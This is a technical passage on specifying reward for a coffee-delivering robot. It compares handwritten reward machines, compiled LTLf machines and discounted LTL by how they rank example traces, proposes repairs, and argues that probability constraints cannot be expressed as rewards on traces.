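Suppose the owner ranks them in this order, since going without coffee is better than having a broken vase. The table gives their scores with a discount factor of 0.99 under the handwritten machine, the compiled LTLf machine and the discounted formula F_λ(c ∧ F_λ o) ∧ G_λ ¬d. The compiled machine gives a reward of 0.01 for each step at which the formula is true so far.

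| Trace | Handwritten machine | Compiled machine | Discounted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Slow | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | 0.904 | 0.357 | 0.453 |

None of the three gives the owner's ranking. The handwritten machine puts the careless run first, because the machine stops before the vase breaks. The discounted formula puts the careless run above the slow run. The compiled machine puts it just below the slow run but still above the idle one. Plain LTL reverses no pair, but it ties the good run with the slow one and the careless run with the idle one, because the first two satisfy the formula and the other two don't.

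An obvious repair is to let the handwritten machine keep watching after the delivery and give a penalty of 2 for a breakage. The careless run then scores −0.19 and the ranking is right. But if the vase breaks at step 200 instead of step 60, the score is 0.64, well above the slow run. Because late breakages count for less, the designer should always include a late version of each bad trace. (If the monitor has a cap on its memory, the list also needs a trace that exceeds the cap.)

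A better repair is to give the reward only once the robot has delivered the coffee and returned to its charger, impose a penalty of 1 for any breakage before that, and end the run when either happens. If the return trip takes 15 steps, the good run scores 0.70, the slow one 0.31, the idle one 0 and the careless one −0.55. A breakage at step 200 scores −0.13, and any run with a breakage scores below 0, however late the breakage happens. This version also has a tie, because a robot that delivers the coffee and then stays in the office scores 0, the same as the idle one. The owner can decide whether that tie matters.

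Rerunning the traces with one label changed shows how much the specification depends on the sensors. If {c} is missing from the good run, for example, that run scores 0.

Even if the scores rank the traces correctly, the learner can choose badly when the sizes of the scores are wrong, because it compares averages over many runs. This is how it came to prefer the short route to the office at γ = 0.99. With the repaired machine, a robot that can either stand still or gamble between the good run and the careless one will gamble unless the chance of the careless run exceeds 56%, a risk few owners would accept. For an owner who would accept at most a 5% chance, the penalty must be about 24 instead of 1. After ranking the traces, the designer should therefore ask what risk of a bad trace the owner would accept for a chance at a good one, and set the rewards to match.

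### Objectives that no score on traces can express

Some intentions don't concern individual traces. Suppose the robot has to make one delivery, and the owner wants the coffee as soon as possible on average, with at most a 5% chance of breaking something. The short route to the office has a 10% risk of a breakage, and the long route is safe. If these are the only options, the robot should toss a fair coin to choose between them. It then breaks something 5% of the time and takes less time on average than on the long route.

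No reward machine can make the coin toss the only optimal policy. The coin toss's expected return is the average of the two routes' returns, so always taking one of the routes does at least as well. But always taking the short route breaks the owner's limit, and always taking the long one is slower than necessary. The same argument applies to the satisfaction probability of an LTL formula, to discounted LTL, and to any other objective that averages scores given to individual traces. Adding memory or changing the discount factor doesn't help. The owner can't find this problem by ranking traces, because the limit applies to how often something happens, not to any single run.

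*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and orders them by what they can express. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, for example, keeps several returns separate, so a designer can set a limit on one and maximise another. The paper points out that many methods for learning a reward from people assume that a Markovian reward can express the objective, and calls for methods that work with a wider range of specifications. Roy and Huang's query method isn't restricted to Markovian rewards, but it searches only LTLf formulas. An owner who wants a 5% limit could answer every question about traces correctly and still get a formula that omits the limit.
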